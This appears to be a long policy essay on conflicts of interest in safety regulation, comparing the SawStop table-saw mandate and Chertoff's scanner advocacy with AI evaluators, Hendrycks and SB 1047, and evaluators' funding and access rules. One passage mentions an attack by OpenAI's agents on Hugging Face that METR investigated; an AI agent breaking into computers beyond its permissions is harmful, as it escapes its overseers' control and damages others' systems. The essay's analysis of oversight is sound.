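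The safety case was strong. The agency estimated that table-saw blades caused about 49,000 medically treated injuries a year, at a total cost of $3.97 billion. Amputations made up 9 percent of the injuries but more than half of the cost. Pain and suffering, which the agency valued using jury awards, accounted for 69 percent of the total. The agency assumed that the technology would prevent 90 percent of this harm. For a bench saw, the smallest and cheapest type, it estimated a benefit of $3,153 over the saw's life and a likely price increase of $285 to $700. Across the whole market, it expected benefits to exceed costs by $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year.

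Most of the 437 comments on the 2017 proposal opposed it. Woodworkers complained that many people would no longer be able to afford a saw, and the CPSC expected the cheapest ones to more than double in price, to at least $400. Some commenters who owned a SawStop still wanted others to be free to buy something cheaper. The Power Tool Institute, which represents manufacturers, said that a voluntary standard, which had required better blade guards since 2010, was already working. One of the CPSC's own studies gave this argument some support, finding that injuries were about seven times as likely on saws that did not meet the standard. But the study covered only 2017, and careful people may have been more likely to buy the newer saws. Emergency rooms treated an estimated 30,100 blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021, even though the new guards had become more common. People removing the guards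 may explain this. In the institute's own accident data, more than half of the injured people whose saws had the new guard had taken it off.

The two sides also disagreed about the cost of redesigning saws, and each had a financial reason to favor its own figure. The institute estimated $2 million to $10 million per manufacturer. Gass said tooling had cost SawStop about $200,000 for its first large saw and $700,000 for its first bench saw. These figures are not directly comparable, because a manufacturer may sell several models. *CPSC Seeks Comments on Its Proposed Safety Standard Addressing Blade Contact Injuries* (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2023) gives the CPSC's later estimate of $100,000 to $700,000 per model, which is much closer to Gass's figures.

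The manufacturers' best objection concerned patents. In *COPF Letter to TTS and SawStop*, Peter Feldman, then a CPSC commissioner, cited a staff finding that Gass had more than 100 patents on the technology by 2016, and noted that nobody had promised to license them to competitors on fair terms (Feldman, 2023). Bosch had developed a rival system, and in 2015 SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission. In January 2017, the trade commission barred Bosch from importing and selling its saws because they infringed two SawStop patents. In CPSC tests, the Bosch saw had cut 1.8 to 2.5 millimeters into the probe and the SawStop 1.5 to 2.8, so they protected a finger about equally well. SawStop was entitled to enforce its patents, but it was keeping a safer saw off the market while its founder was asking the government to require them.

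*Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech* (Stuart, 2024) quotes letters that Grizzly, a competitor of SawStop, gave to the CPSC. In July 2011, Gass told Grizzly that if it was serious about getting a license, it should encourage the CPSC to adopt new standards as soon as possible. In September, he said that SawStop was now established and could earn more by selling a saw itself than by collecting a royalty on one of Grizzly's. If the CPSC imposed a mandate, SawStop would offer "non-discriminatory licenses to all manufacturers".

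This makes commercial sense because each license helps a competitor take sales from SawStop, unless a mandate lets SawStop collect a royalty on nearly every table saw sold in the country. The CPSC estimated that manufacturers shipped 746,000 to 995,000 table saws a year between 2018 and 2020. If SawStop earned a hypothetical $50 royalty on each of 800,000 saws, it would receive $40 million a year. The letters are therefore good evidence of regulatory entrepreneurship in SawStop's licensing business, but not in its business of selling saws, which grew without a mandate.

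Gass's promise also set no limit on the price, since a license that costs every manufacturer the same is non-discriminatory even if it is very expensive. Stanley Black & Decker, a large toolmaker, asked the CPSC not to impose the rule unless SawStop also committed to fair and reasonable terms. By then SawStop belonged to TTS, a German company that had bought it in 2017. When Grizzly asked again about a license in August 2023, SawStop's chief executive replied, "I don't see a licensing agreement in our near future."

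In February 2024 the same chief executive, Matt Howard, offered to dedicate one patent to the public once the CPSC had mandated the technology. He told the commission, "We are not a gatekeeper." That May, SawStop sued the equipment maker Felder over three other patents. The CPSC had cited Felder's technology as evidence that manufacturers would have an alternative to SawStop's. *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) called the suit proof that SawStop was "very much a gatekeeper". The pledge may have had some value if the donated patent was a major obstacle, but the lawsuit showed that other patents were obstacles too.

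The mandate never took effect. On August 20, 2025, under new leadership, the CPSC (2025) announced that it would drop this and several other proposals, and the Federal Register (2025) recorded the formal withdrawal on September 29. To revive the mandate, the agency would have to start with a new proposal. Consumer advocates called the decision "politics and cruelty" and predicted more amputations, according to ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws*. Feldman, by then acting chairman, took credit in January 2026 for having "prevented a would-be table saw monopoly". The CPSC (2026) described the abandoned rule as a mandate for a single patented technology, but the 2023 text would have allowed any system that passed the test. Competitors might not have been able to build one without infringing a SawStop patent.

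Yandle predicted that patent holders would not support performance standards, which let companies meet a target however they like. SawStop's Gass did ask for one, but this may not contradict Yandle's reasoning, because a patent holder has little to fear from a performance standard if its patents cover most of the practical ways to meet it.

The CPSC never imposed the rule, so it would be wrong to say that SawStop captured the agency. The manufacturers got the result that their trade group had requested, but this doesn't prove that they captured it either, because the agency's new leadership was dropping many rules and had its own reasons for opposing this one.

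Gass had a conflict of interest and was apparently right about the injuries. The CPSC used his data, including more than 7,000 activations of the brake without a severe injury, but it also bought saws and tested them itself. An agency that can repeat a company's tests doesn't have to trust the company. SawStop's offers in 2011 and 2024 both depended on getting the mandate first, which made it easy for opponents to argue that the company wanted royalties more than safety. By contrast, Gray Swan promised in 2024, while SB 1047 was still pending, not to become a compliance auditor whether or not the bill became law.

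AI safety companies have had less control over their market than SawStop had over its own, and SB 1047 would not have changed that. The closest equivalent to Gass's patents would be a government license that only one company held, which could happen temporarily under the FRONTIER Act.

### Michael Chertoff and the airport scanners

Everyone involved in the table-saw rulemaking could find out that Gass owned the patents, but many people had not heard of the commercial interest behind a dispute in early 2010. Michael Chertoff founded a consulting firm after leaving office as US secretary of homeland security in January 2009. After a passenger tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 with explosives hidden in his underwear, Chertoff gave a series of interviews in favor of full-body scanners at airports. His firm's clients included Rapiscan, which made such scanners. The Washington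 Post reported the connection, and an airline passengers' group accused him of abusing the public's trust for private gain.

Chertoff had supported scanners while in office, so his opinion probably did not come from his client, and he acknowledged the relationship when CNN asked about it. But viewers who knew him only as a former security chief had no reason to discount what he said. A one-sentence disclosure at the start of each interview would have resolved most of the complaint. Disclosure would not have resolved the objection to SawStop's patents, which concerned what the company might do with a mandate. Hendrycks' testimony in July 2024, two weeks before Gray Swan's launch, resembles Chertoff's interviews more than Gass's petition, unless he told legislators about his stake.

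The CPSC considered requiring people who, like Gass, filed petitions or spoke at its hearings to disclose their interests. After almost two years without progress, it abandoned the idea in August 2025, the same month it announced the end of the table-saw rule (PolicyRisk's *CPSC Abandons Interest Disclosure Rules for Public Comments* (2025)).

### Do evaluators want to be referees?

The broadest recent attack on AI evaluators is Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). The foundation, which campaigns against what it regards as censorship, describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety organizations produce and interpret alarming incidents, and donors subsidize journalism about the risks. In its account, public fear then leads to demands that evaluators get more power, and the people who defined the danger become candidates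 to be its "official referees". The foundation singles out METR, objecting to its chief executive's support for open borders and to METR's work with the RAND Corporation, a research organization that gets more than half of its money from the federal government.

Some of this is accurate. The FRONTIER Act would let licensed private bodies judge whether the largest developers' safeguards were good enough. Apollo argued for embedded evaluators while preparing to become one. An organization that invents a test, publicizes the worrying results and then gets legal authority to apply the test has power that deserves scrutiny, whether or not it makes a profit.

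But the accusation against METR doesn't fit the concept of regulatory entrepreneurship well. METR is a nonprofit that says it takes no funding from frontier labs, so a mandate could bring it influence and perhaps grants, but it has no shareholders who would profit. Apollo fits better because it is a company with something to sell. Even so, OpenAI agreed to Apollo's pilot without being legally required to, and outsiders can't know how much Apollo is counting on a law without seeing its forecasts.

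The evidence for capture is weaker still. Federal testing of advanced models was voluntary when the foundation published its article, so evaluators had no federal mandate to shape in their favor. The agencies that write the criteria for IVOs and auditors over the next few years could prove the foundation right, particularly if they let a few organizations define good testing and then allow only those organizations to do it.

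It is easier to check whether evaluators exaggerate danger than whether they do so to gain power, because other researchers can repeat a test and see whether the results are as alarming. Some of the evidence also comes from outside tests, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which METR investigated but did not stage. The political opinions of METR's chief executive have little bearing on whether an AI agent broke into a computer, though they might be relevant if METR judged political speech.

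The foundation fears that AI safety will become a way to control speech. Its main example is Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 suggested alternatives to both banning Donald Trump from Facebook and restoring his account, such as delaying his posts for seven days. In 2023 Ovadya joined a committee advising OpenAI on ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in public participation in setting rules for AI. Those experiments concerned questions such as how an assistant should discuss public figures. This is very different from testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon, but both can be called "safety". Legislators could answer the foundation's objection by limiting mandatory audits to specific catastrophic risks and stating that auditors have no authority over the political content of a model's answers.

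The foundation also complains that investors in AI labs support the institutions that assess those labs. If so, that is a reason to worry that evaluators will be too lenient, but it is not evidence that they exaggerate the danger.

Trump administration officials have attacked effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many of its followers work on AI safety. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September and that a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Forlini says opponents of regulation use such rhetoric to discredit wider public anxiety about AI. In a Politico poll, 63 percent of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying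 humanity.

In Yandle's terms, these officials are accusing people of being Baptists, or sincere believers. If anything, sincerity weakens the accusation of profiteering, because a person who expects a catastrophe has a reason to campaign even without a profit.

### Do large labs want rules that hurt their rivals?

The other common accusation is about the AI developers themselves. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was damaging startups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that startups were among its most important customers and that SB 53, which the company had supported, exempted smaller developers. Stokel-Walker (2026) argued in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that big American labs were warning of danger just as cheaper,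 open-weight Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, were eroding their commercial advantage.

Capture is the right word for this accusation because the labs are the regulated industry. A large lab could rationally accept the cost of regulation if that cost drove out smaller competitors. For example, a $2 million annual audit would take 0.02 percent of the revenue of a developer that earns $10 billion, but 10 percent of the revenue of one that earns $20 million.

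The thresholds in recent laws make that strategy hard to carry out. SB 53's main duties and the Illinois audit mandate do not apply to developers with less than $500 million in revenue. California lawmakers had raised their threshold to that level, which exempted more of Anthropic's smaller rivals. The FRONTIER Act would cover some companies with less revenue, but only if they had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Annual audits at $2 million each would add $6 million over the same period, or 0.6 percent of that $1 billion minimum.

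The timing of the warnings also doesn't show much about their motive. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed CAIS's statement about extinction in May 2023, well before cheap Chinese models seriously threatened their sales. They may have had other commercial reasons for signing, but protection from those models is unlikely to have been one.

The accusation could become strong when a proposed law affects open-weight models. A developer that releases its weights cannot monitor how people use the model or withdraw it later. A law that required either would be almost impossible for that developer to obey, but a lab that keeps its weights private could comply fairly easily. Such a law might be justified if open models were dangerous enough. But if OpenAI or Anthropic proposed it, legislators would have good reason to ask for evidence from someone who did not compete with those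 models.

So far, the public record contains better evidence that developers have weakened rules than that they have used rules against rivals. Anthropic asked for the change to SB 1047 that prevented the attorney general from suing before harm was imminent, and lawmakers removed SB 53's audit requirement to satisfy the bill's opponents. Neither episode proves capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires a consistent pattern and a loss to the public. But both fit Stigler's theory more closely than anything the evaluators have done, because in each case the industry's objections led to lighter regulation.

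## Whether a financial interest discredits an argument for regulation

Accusations against AI safety founders and AI labs usually start from the fact that somebody would gain from a rule, and often leave the audience to conclude that the rule is bad. The full argument has four steps:

1. The advocate gains if the rule passes.
2. People who stand to gain from a rule tend to overstate the case for it.
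3. So the advocate's word deserves less weight.
4. So the rule is probably bad.

Pirate Wires did not argue that SB 1047 itself was a bad bill, though it mentioned in passing that people had criticized the bill as impractical and likely to slow innovation.

### From the advocate's gain to the rule's faults

An "ad hominem" attack targets the arguer rather than the argument, and it is circumstantial if it cites the arguer's situation, such as a job or an investment. Older textbooks treated all such attacks as fallacies, but the philosopher Douglas Walton argued that many are reasonable. In one of his examples, a woman argues that people exaggerate the problem of acid rain, and her opponent points out that she sits on the board of a coal company. Her board seat is a good reason for caution, because she may have paid less attention to the evidence against her view. But treating it as a refutation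 would be a fallacy, because it has no bearing on how much damage acid rain does.

Walton used "circumstantial" more narrowly than most writers, for cases where people's conduct contradicts their advice, as when a smoker tells others to quit. He classed the coal example as an accusation of bias, and the charge against Hendrycks is of the same kind. Walton also thought the setting matters. People expect more balance from a scientist reporting results than from a union negotiating wages, from which they expect none. Hendrycks was both a campaigner and an expert witness, so his listeners could reasonably expect more balance from him than from a lobbyist.

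Hendrycks plausibly stood to gain from SB 1047 while he held his shares, but this was not certain. The bill gave developers a reason to test their models, but supporting it could annoy the developers Gray Swan hoped to sell to. In August 2024, Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported that Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter had joined the board of OpenAI, which opposed the bill.

People tend to overstate the case for rules that benefit them, but not always. Campaigners with no money at stake exaggerate too, so critics would have to show that Hendrycks's shares made him exaggerate more than his convictions alone would have. The effect could be hard to detect, because a biased person can say only true things and still look harder for evidence on one side.

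If the tendency exists, an advocate's word deserves less weight, but only on matters where listeners must take it on trust. Hendrycks' claim that the bill required audits like those of an accounting firm was easy to check against the text, which mostly supported it. His claims about Gray Swan's plans were much harder to check, as was his judgment of how likely an AI catastrophe is, which no document can settle.

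An advocate's financial interest in regulation is a reason to trust their word less, but it is not evidence that they are wrong. Stephen Gass expected to profit from a rule on table saws, and the saws were still injuring tens of thousands of people a year.

### How much less weight

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a belief in the light of new evidence. Here the evidence is that an advocate has endorsed a bill, and the listener wants to know whether the bill is good:

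chance the bill is good = (p × g) ÷ (p × g + (1 − p) × b)

In this formula, p is the chance the listener gave the bill of being good before hearing the advocate, g is the chance that the advocate would back a good bill, and b is the chance that the advocate would back a bad one.

Suppose a listener thinks a bill is as likely to be good as bad. Out of 100 good bills and 100 bad ones, an advocate with no stake might back 90 of the good and 30 of the bad, so a bill they endorse has a 75 percent chance of being good (90 in 120). An advocate with a stake might back 95 of the good and 70 of the bad, which lowers the chance to 58 percent (95 in 165). The stake therefore reduces the endorsement's effect on the listener's confidence by about two-thirds, from 25 points to 8.

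The table adds three other invented advocates. In each case, the listener starts at 50 percent.

| Advocate | Backs a good bill | Backs a bad bill | Chance an endorsed bill is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Would profit from the bill | 95% | 70% | 58% |
| Sold a stake but is publicly committed to the bill | 90% | 45% | 67% |
| Would lose money from the bill | 60% | 10% | 86% |
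| Profits mainly from the bill's flaws | 60% | 80% | 43% |

An advocate's support makes a bill look worse only if the advocate prefers bad bills to good ones, so a critic who cites a financial interest must also show that preference. An advocate can have it when the wasteful part of a rule is the profitable part, as it was for the bootleggers in Yandle's theory. A founder who sells cheap, lenient audits, for example, might prefer a law that accepts them to one that demands thorough work. Nobody has produced evidence that Hendrycks had such a preference.

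An endorsement also matters less to people who study the bill themselves. If a careful reader is nine times as likely to be persuaded by a good bill as by a bad one, then finding the bill persuasive multiplies the odds that it is good by nine. The probability that the bill is good rises from 75 to 96 percent with one advocate's endorsement and from 58 to 92 percent with the other's, so the gap between the two advocates shrinks from 17 points to 4. This assumes that the reader's judgment is independent of the advocate's. The gap would shrink less if the advocate also supplied most of the reader's arguments and evidence.

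People who had no time to read SB 1047 could consider the views of supporters who had not founded Gray Swan. Transformer reported that the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig had written to Newsom in favor of the bill, calling it "remarkably light-touch". Their joint letter is weaker evidence than four separate endorsements would be, because people who sign a letter together have often persuaded one another. Bengio also wrote in Fortune (2024) that the bill would encourage research and development in AI safety. He worked in that field and had just become scientific director of a British government program on it, so a determined critic could find an interest there too.

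### Support that continues after the money has gone

People who no longer have a financial stake in a bill have less reason to back a bad one, so their continued support is better evidence that the bill is good than their earlier support was. Support from someone who never had a stake is better evidence still, because a former shareholder who changed position after months of campaigning would be embarrassed and might seem to be admitting that the money had mattered. The former shareholder in the table therefore backs more bad bills than the advocate who never held shares.

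Hendrycks kept supporting SB 1047 after he announced his divestment. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, listed him as a speaker in a September 12, 2024 debate on whether the bill would do more good than harm, while it was awaiting Newsom's decision. By then he could have left the campaign without attracting much attention, and if he had backed the bill mainly for the money, he had little reason left to defend it.

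Some people gave Hendrycks no credit for divesting. A reader of Astral Codex Ten wrote that he "was caught with his hand in the cookie jar and only then divested". The complaint about timing is fair, since he still held the shares when he testified. But he could have kept the shares and ignored the accusation, or kept them and left the campaign to his colleagues. When he had to choose, he preferred the campaign, or at least his reputation as a campaigner, to the shares. How much that choice proves depends on what the shares were worth, which the public doesn't know.

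Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is stronger evidence of sincerity, because he left before any of his equity vested and before he had made the public warnings that might have led people to question his motives. He still gained attention, which can be valuable to a campaigner. His post announcing the resignation had more than 115 million views when Axios interviewed him, though he could hardly have counted on that many.

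### Belief that came before the company

A founder's opinion about AI can lead to the financial interest, though critics tend to assume the reverse. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous may, for that reason, both start a company that tests it and support a law that requires testing. If that is common, most founders of AI safety companies will favor such laws even if money has never changed anyone's mind. The overlap between owning a safety company and wanting regulation therefore doesn't show which came first.

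Dates can help show whether an advocate's concern came before the financial interest. According to TIME, Hendrycks was a doctoral student in 2021 when he predicted on an online forum that Elon Musk would rejoin "the fight to build safe advanced AI" in 2023. He founded CAIS after finishing his doctorate, and it published its statement about extinction more than a year before Gray Swan launched. His concern about AI safety therefore came before the company's products.

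The 2021 post does not show whether Hendrycks already wanted mandatory testing, since a person can believe for years that AI is dangerous without favoring any particular law. Owning a business can also make people slower to give up a belief they held before they started it. If new research suggested that testing was useless, the owner of a testing company would find that harder to accept than a professor with no shares would.

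A dated statement supporting the same kind of rule, from before the founder had any prospect of shares, would be better evidence. Support for rules that would hurt the company would be better still. For example, a founder who sells tests might back a free government testing service, or a ban on training the most dangerous models, which would leave fewer models to test. The founder might also oppose a clause that would benefit the company, such as one that let only existing suppliers apply for a license.

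Hendrycks faced a small test of this kind in June 2024. The Assembly's privacy committee deleted the arrangement that could have given legal weight to the findings of companies like Gray Swan, and he testified for the bill 12 days after the date on the amended text. But the same amendments made outside audits compulsory, so the new version was not clearly worse for Gray Swan, which makes it hard to infer his motives from his testimony.

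Musk's endorsement shows how easily people can misuse this method. The bill could have cost his company xAI money, so he looks like the advocate in the table who would lose from regulation. Some readers of Astral Codex Ten accepted that he sincerely cared about AI safety. Others replied that xAI was behind its competitors and would benefit if the law slowed everybody down. If Musk had opposed the bill, critics could have pointed to xAI's compliance costs. Self-interest can explain either choice, so his choice is poor evidence of it. A critic should say what a selfish person would do before finding out what the accused did.

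### What the bill's opponents had at stake

Investors in AI companies had an obvious reason to dislike SB 1047. In its letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that it had more than $35 billion in committed capital and managed funds with holdings in nearly 100 AI development firms. It offered this as proof of its "keen insight" into the technology. The same sentence disclosed well enough what the firm could lose, even if that wasn't its purpose. As with Hendrycks, the firm's expertise and financial interest came from the same work.

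The firm's arguments need checking as much as his do. It claimed that the bill would burden startups because even early-stage AI companies routinely spent more than $100 million on training. As evidence, it cited startups that had raised more than $100 million, but a company can raise that much without spending it all on one model. The firm also said that at least three existing models exceeded a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations. In the text it quoted, that threshold applied to fine-tuning, meaning further training of a model that the bill already covered. The three models came from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the firm appears to have counted the computing power used in their original training.

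The firm was right on two other points, which anyone who dismissed its letter because of its investments would have missed. The bill text it quoted set no minimum cost for a fine-tuned model, and the final version added one of $10 million. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener cited that threshold as a sign that the bill reflected the concerns of open-source developers. The firm also warned that auditors would struggle without standard ways to measure AI safety, and the Center for Democracy and Technology still considered effective assessment an open challenge two years later.

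Fei-Fei Li's interest was much less visible. Her 2024 article in Fortune did not mention Andreessen Horowitz's investment in her start-up, World Labs. The investment was already public, as Transformer had relayed a Financial Times report of it more than two weeks earlier, but readers of the article would have had to look for it. Readers could also have found Hendrycks' stake in Gray Swan by looking for it, but only after the company launched.

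Li's main worry was that the bill would damage open-source AI, partly because it would require developers to be able to shut models down. Carnegie noted that amendments had limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer", which partly addresses this worry. Developers might still hesitate to publish a model if they could be blamed for what others did with it. Li's investors have no bearing on whether that fear was justified.

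When Newsom vetoed the bill, he proposed a task force of researchers, led by Li, to develop guardrails for future legislation, Fortune (2024) reported. By then World Labs had raised $230 million. Someone advising a governor on future rules has a greater need to disclose such an interest than an opinion writer does, because the governor has the power to act on the advice.

Some of the opposition's money was harder to trace. Transformer found that the American Edge Project, which had received $38 million from Meta in 2019 and 2020, spent $150,000 to $190,000 on Facebook ads between February and June 2024. More than 150 of the ads warned that regulating AI would hurt small businesses or help China overtake the United States. The group's latest tax return available at the time showed another $47.5 million from a source it did not have to name. Viewers could not tell whose interests the ads served.

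Supporters of SB 1047 also made weak accusations. Transformer pointed out that Google, which opposed the bill, was the biggest donor to Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress who had written to Wiener against it. Astral Codex Ten asked whether Nancy Pelosi's investments in AI had influenced her opposition, but produced no evidence of this and admitted that the idea was conspiratorial. It also offered the more ordinary explanation that Pelosi represents San Francisco and has many friends and donors among technology investors. Like the charge against Hendrycks, these claims identify a possible motive but don't address the bill's merits.

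### Hendrycks' challenge to the investors

Hendrycks told TechCrunch, a technology news site, that he had divested to send a clear signal, and he challenged the billionaire venture capitalists opposing the bill to prove their motives by doing the same. The test was unequal because he could give up one holding and keep his job, while Andreessen Horowitz invests other people's money, owes them a return, and would have to leave the AI business to do the same. Its refusal to sell its stakes in nearly 100 companies therefore shows very little about whether its partners believed what they wrote.

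It would have been fairer to ask investors to disclose their AI holdings whenever they wrote or spoke about the bill, or to let people without such holdings lead the campaign. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz and one of the bill's most forceful opponents, later suggested something like the second option. *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* (Brice, 2024) reports that he was tired of venture capitalists taking the lead. He said this in December 2024, more than two months after the veto, when stepping back could no longer hurt his side's campaign against the bill.

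At least one prominent critic of AI regulation did sell his stakes in AI companies. David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of regulatory capture while advising the White House, had himself been accused of taking the government job for personal gain. *Trump's AI, Crypto Czar David Sacks Divests Stake In xAI* (Haider, 2026) reports his reply that he had given up stakes in xAI and the chip company Groq to avoid conflicts of interest. xAI competes with Anthropic, so if Sacks sold before he made his accusation in October 2025, it deserves more weight than it would from a shareholder, but either way it needs evidence about Anthropic.

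### The outlet that accused him

The founder of Pirate Wires, Mike Solana, was also an executive at Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Pirate Wires did not mention this in its article about Hendrycks. Founders Fund may have had much the same reason as Andreessen Horowitz to dislike the bill, and a reader could fairly have wanted to know about the link.

There is no evidence that the firm had any say in the article, and the link barely weakens the central accusation. Hendrycks called the article "full of misrepresentations and errors", according to Transformer, and Pirate Wires corrected two points. Neither correction concerned his role at Gray Swan, which readers could confirm on the company's website. The outlet's possible bias matters more for the article's predictions about his future power over the industry, because those rested on the writer's judgment.

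### Whether the opponents' interests answer the charge

The money on the other side doesn't show that Hendrycks had no conflict of interest, though his supporters often pointed to it when replying to the accusation. If two witnesses in a trial have both taken payments, the jury should be wary of both, even if one was paid more.

The reply does work against people who discount only one side, because naming the other side's interest corrects their mistake. Suppose an investor who would lose money from regulation opposes 95 percent of bad bills and 70 percent of good ones, mirroring the figures for the advocate with a stake. A listener who starts at a 50 percent chance that a bill is good, then hears the advocate support it and the investor oppose it, ends at 50 percent, assuming the two decided independently. If the listener discounts the advocate but assumes the investor is disinterested and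 would oppose 90 percent of bad bills and only 30 percent of good ones, the estimate falls to 31 percent.

A listener who is back at 50 percent needs evidence that doesn't depend on either side's honesty. According to Astral Codex Ten, opponents commissioned a poll with slanted wording, and supporters responded with a poll that people from both sides had worded together. In the second poll, Californians favored the bill by 62 percent to 25. Agreeing on the wording is a good way to measure public opinion when nobody trusts the pollster, though the public can be wrong about a technical bill.

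The blog also used share prices to test the claim that SB 1047 would devastate the industry. The day before the veto, prediction markets gave the bill a 33 percent chance of becoming law. If the law would have cut the value of the big AI companies by 10 percent, the veto should have raised their shares by more than 3 percent. Instead, Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 percent on average, the same as the NASDAQ.

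That is decent evidence against a disaster for the largest companies, but a smaller loss could easily go unnoticed, because technology shares often move by a percent or more in a day for unrelated reasons. Three of the four companies also make up a large part of the NASDAQ, so the blog was partly comparing them with themselves. It argued that harm to startups would have lowered the share price of Nvidia, which sells them chips. But Nvidia's biggest customers were very large companies, and Transformer had reported that Google alone had ordered more than 400,000 of Nvidia's new chips. Nvidia could therefore have lost many small customers without much effect on its shares.

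## How audit advocates and evaluators limit their own conflicts

By late 2026, several organizations that test AI models or argue for audits had published rules about whose money they take. Most of these rules are meant to keep evaluators from judging developers too leniently, and very few limit what an organization could gain from a law.

### Advocates that don't plan to sell audits

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit think tank that wants outside audits of frontier developers to become universal. Its co-founder Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI for seven years, said that AVERI was "not trying to get all the Fortune 500 companies as customers" (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). He thought accounting firms, testing companies and new startups could do the audits. A mandate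 would therefore bring AVERI no sales, which removes the most direct conflict. AVERI plans some pilot audits with developers, but Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that they are meant to start the practice rather than expand it.

Some donors to AVERI, which campaigns to make audits universal, have a commercial interest in that goal. One is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), whose insurance depends on audits. Brundage told Kahn that AIUC donated because it saw the value of audits in checking compliance with the standards it was writing.

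AVERI names its donors, so legislators can account for their possible influence. AVERI's staff can also refuse to back a clause that only AIUC would profit from, though this is harder because AIUC is a donor. AVERI's stated limit, that no donor provides a majority of its funding, is weak protection. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, so one donor could have given $3.7 million without breaking the limit.

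AVERI also accepts gifts from current and former employees of frontier developers, but not from executives. Brundage argued that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may be true, but many such employees own shares in the companies whose audits AVERI wants to shape. Five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have also offered AVERI free use of their models.

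AVERI's donors also include Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, California's law on designating private bodies to assess AI. Fathom says it takes no corporate donations, a policy that excludes money from developers and auditing companies but not personal gifts from their major investors. Fathom's Bri Treece also advises AVERI. Given these ties, legislators should give agreement between the two groups less weight than two unconnected endorsements.

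### Taking developers' money or refusing it

METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also turns down donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. AVERI does not turn these down. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, previously wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Under the current rule, no developer can punish METR by canceling a fee or asking its own employees to stop giving.

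METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens", which let it use developers' models for free. It needs this access for its evaluations and other research, and a developer could withdraw it. Refusing company money also does little to limit the influence and grants that METR could gain from a mandate.

Apollo Research follows almost the opposite policy. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the company generally asks the organizations it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses grants and investments from those organizations outside its contracts, and any payment that depends on the result. It also keeps staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the developer.

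There is good reason to charge developers the market price for a defined piece of work, since a developer that instead makes a large, open-ended grant may expect gratitude. But a paying client can still go elsewhere after a harsh report. Apollo's policy also does nothing to reduce what the company and its shareholders would gain from a mandate, which would bring it more work. In its published norms, Apollo promises to communicate truthfully with governments, but it does not commit to telling officials when it would profit from a policy it recommends.

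FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests developers' safeguards, says on its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*, that it charges for-profit developers market rates where practical but caps their combined share at 10 percent of its annual revenue. If FAR.AI received $9 million from other sources, it could earn at most $1 million from developers, so losing any one of them would hurt its finances but not force it to close.

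This cap is unusual because it also limits how much FAR.AI could gain from a mandate. On September 16, 2026, FAR.AI signed a letter, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), that called on the US Senate to make audits of AI models mandatory and independent. If Congress did so and demand for testing rose tenfold, FAR.AI still could not take more than $1 million from developers unless its other income grew. The cap does not cover government contracts, so FAR.AI could earn more from a publicly funded testing program. It could also abandon the cap, which is only its own policy.

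Confidentiality is a weaker point in FAR.AI's arrangements. It often signs agreements that stop it from discussing tests of unreleased models, so the public may never see the results. But it refuses contracts that would prevent it from commenting freely on released models.

SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, asks some companies to cover its costs and does other assessments for free. It states in each public report whether it received funding. Readers could use these disclosures to check whether SecureBio is gentler with developers that pay, but they would need many more reports to draw a reliable conclusion.

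### Access and friendship

Even an evaluator that takes no money from developers needs their permission to study unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how the companies used them. The final report did not need the companies' approval, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But any company could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its confidential information, so readers can't know whether another developer took part and then withdrew.

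METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies led it to offer this silent exit and made it less willing to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. A careful researcher might cut such claims anyway, so it is hard to say how much the public lost. METR stands by its conclusions, and disclosing these pressures at least lets readers take them into account.

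Developers also decide who gets the deepest access. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. It also wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approved of the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

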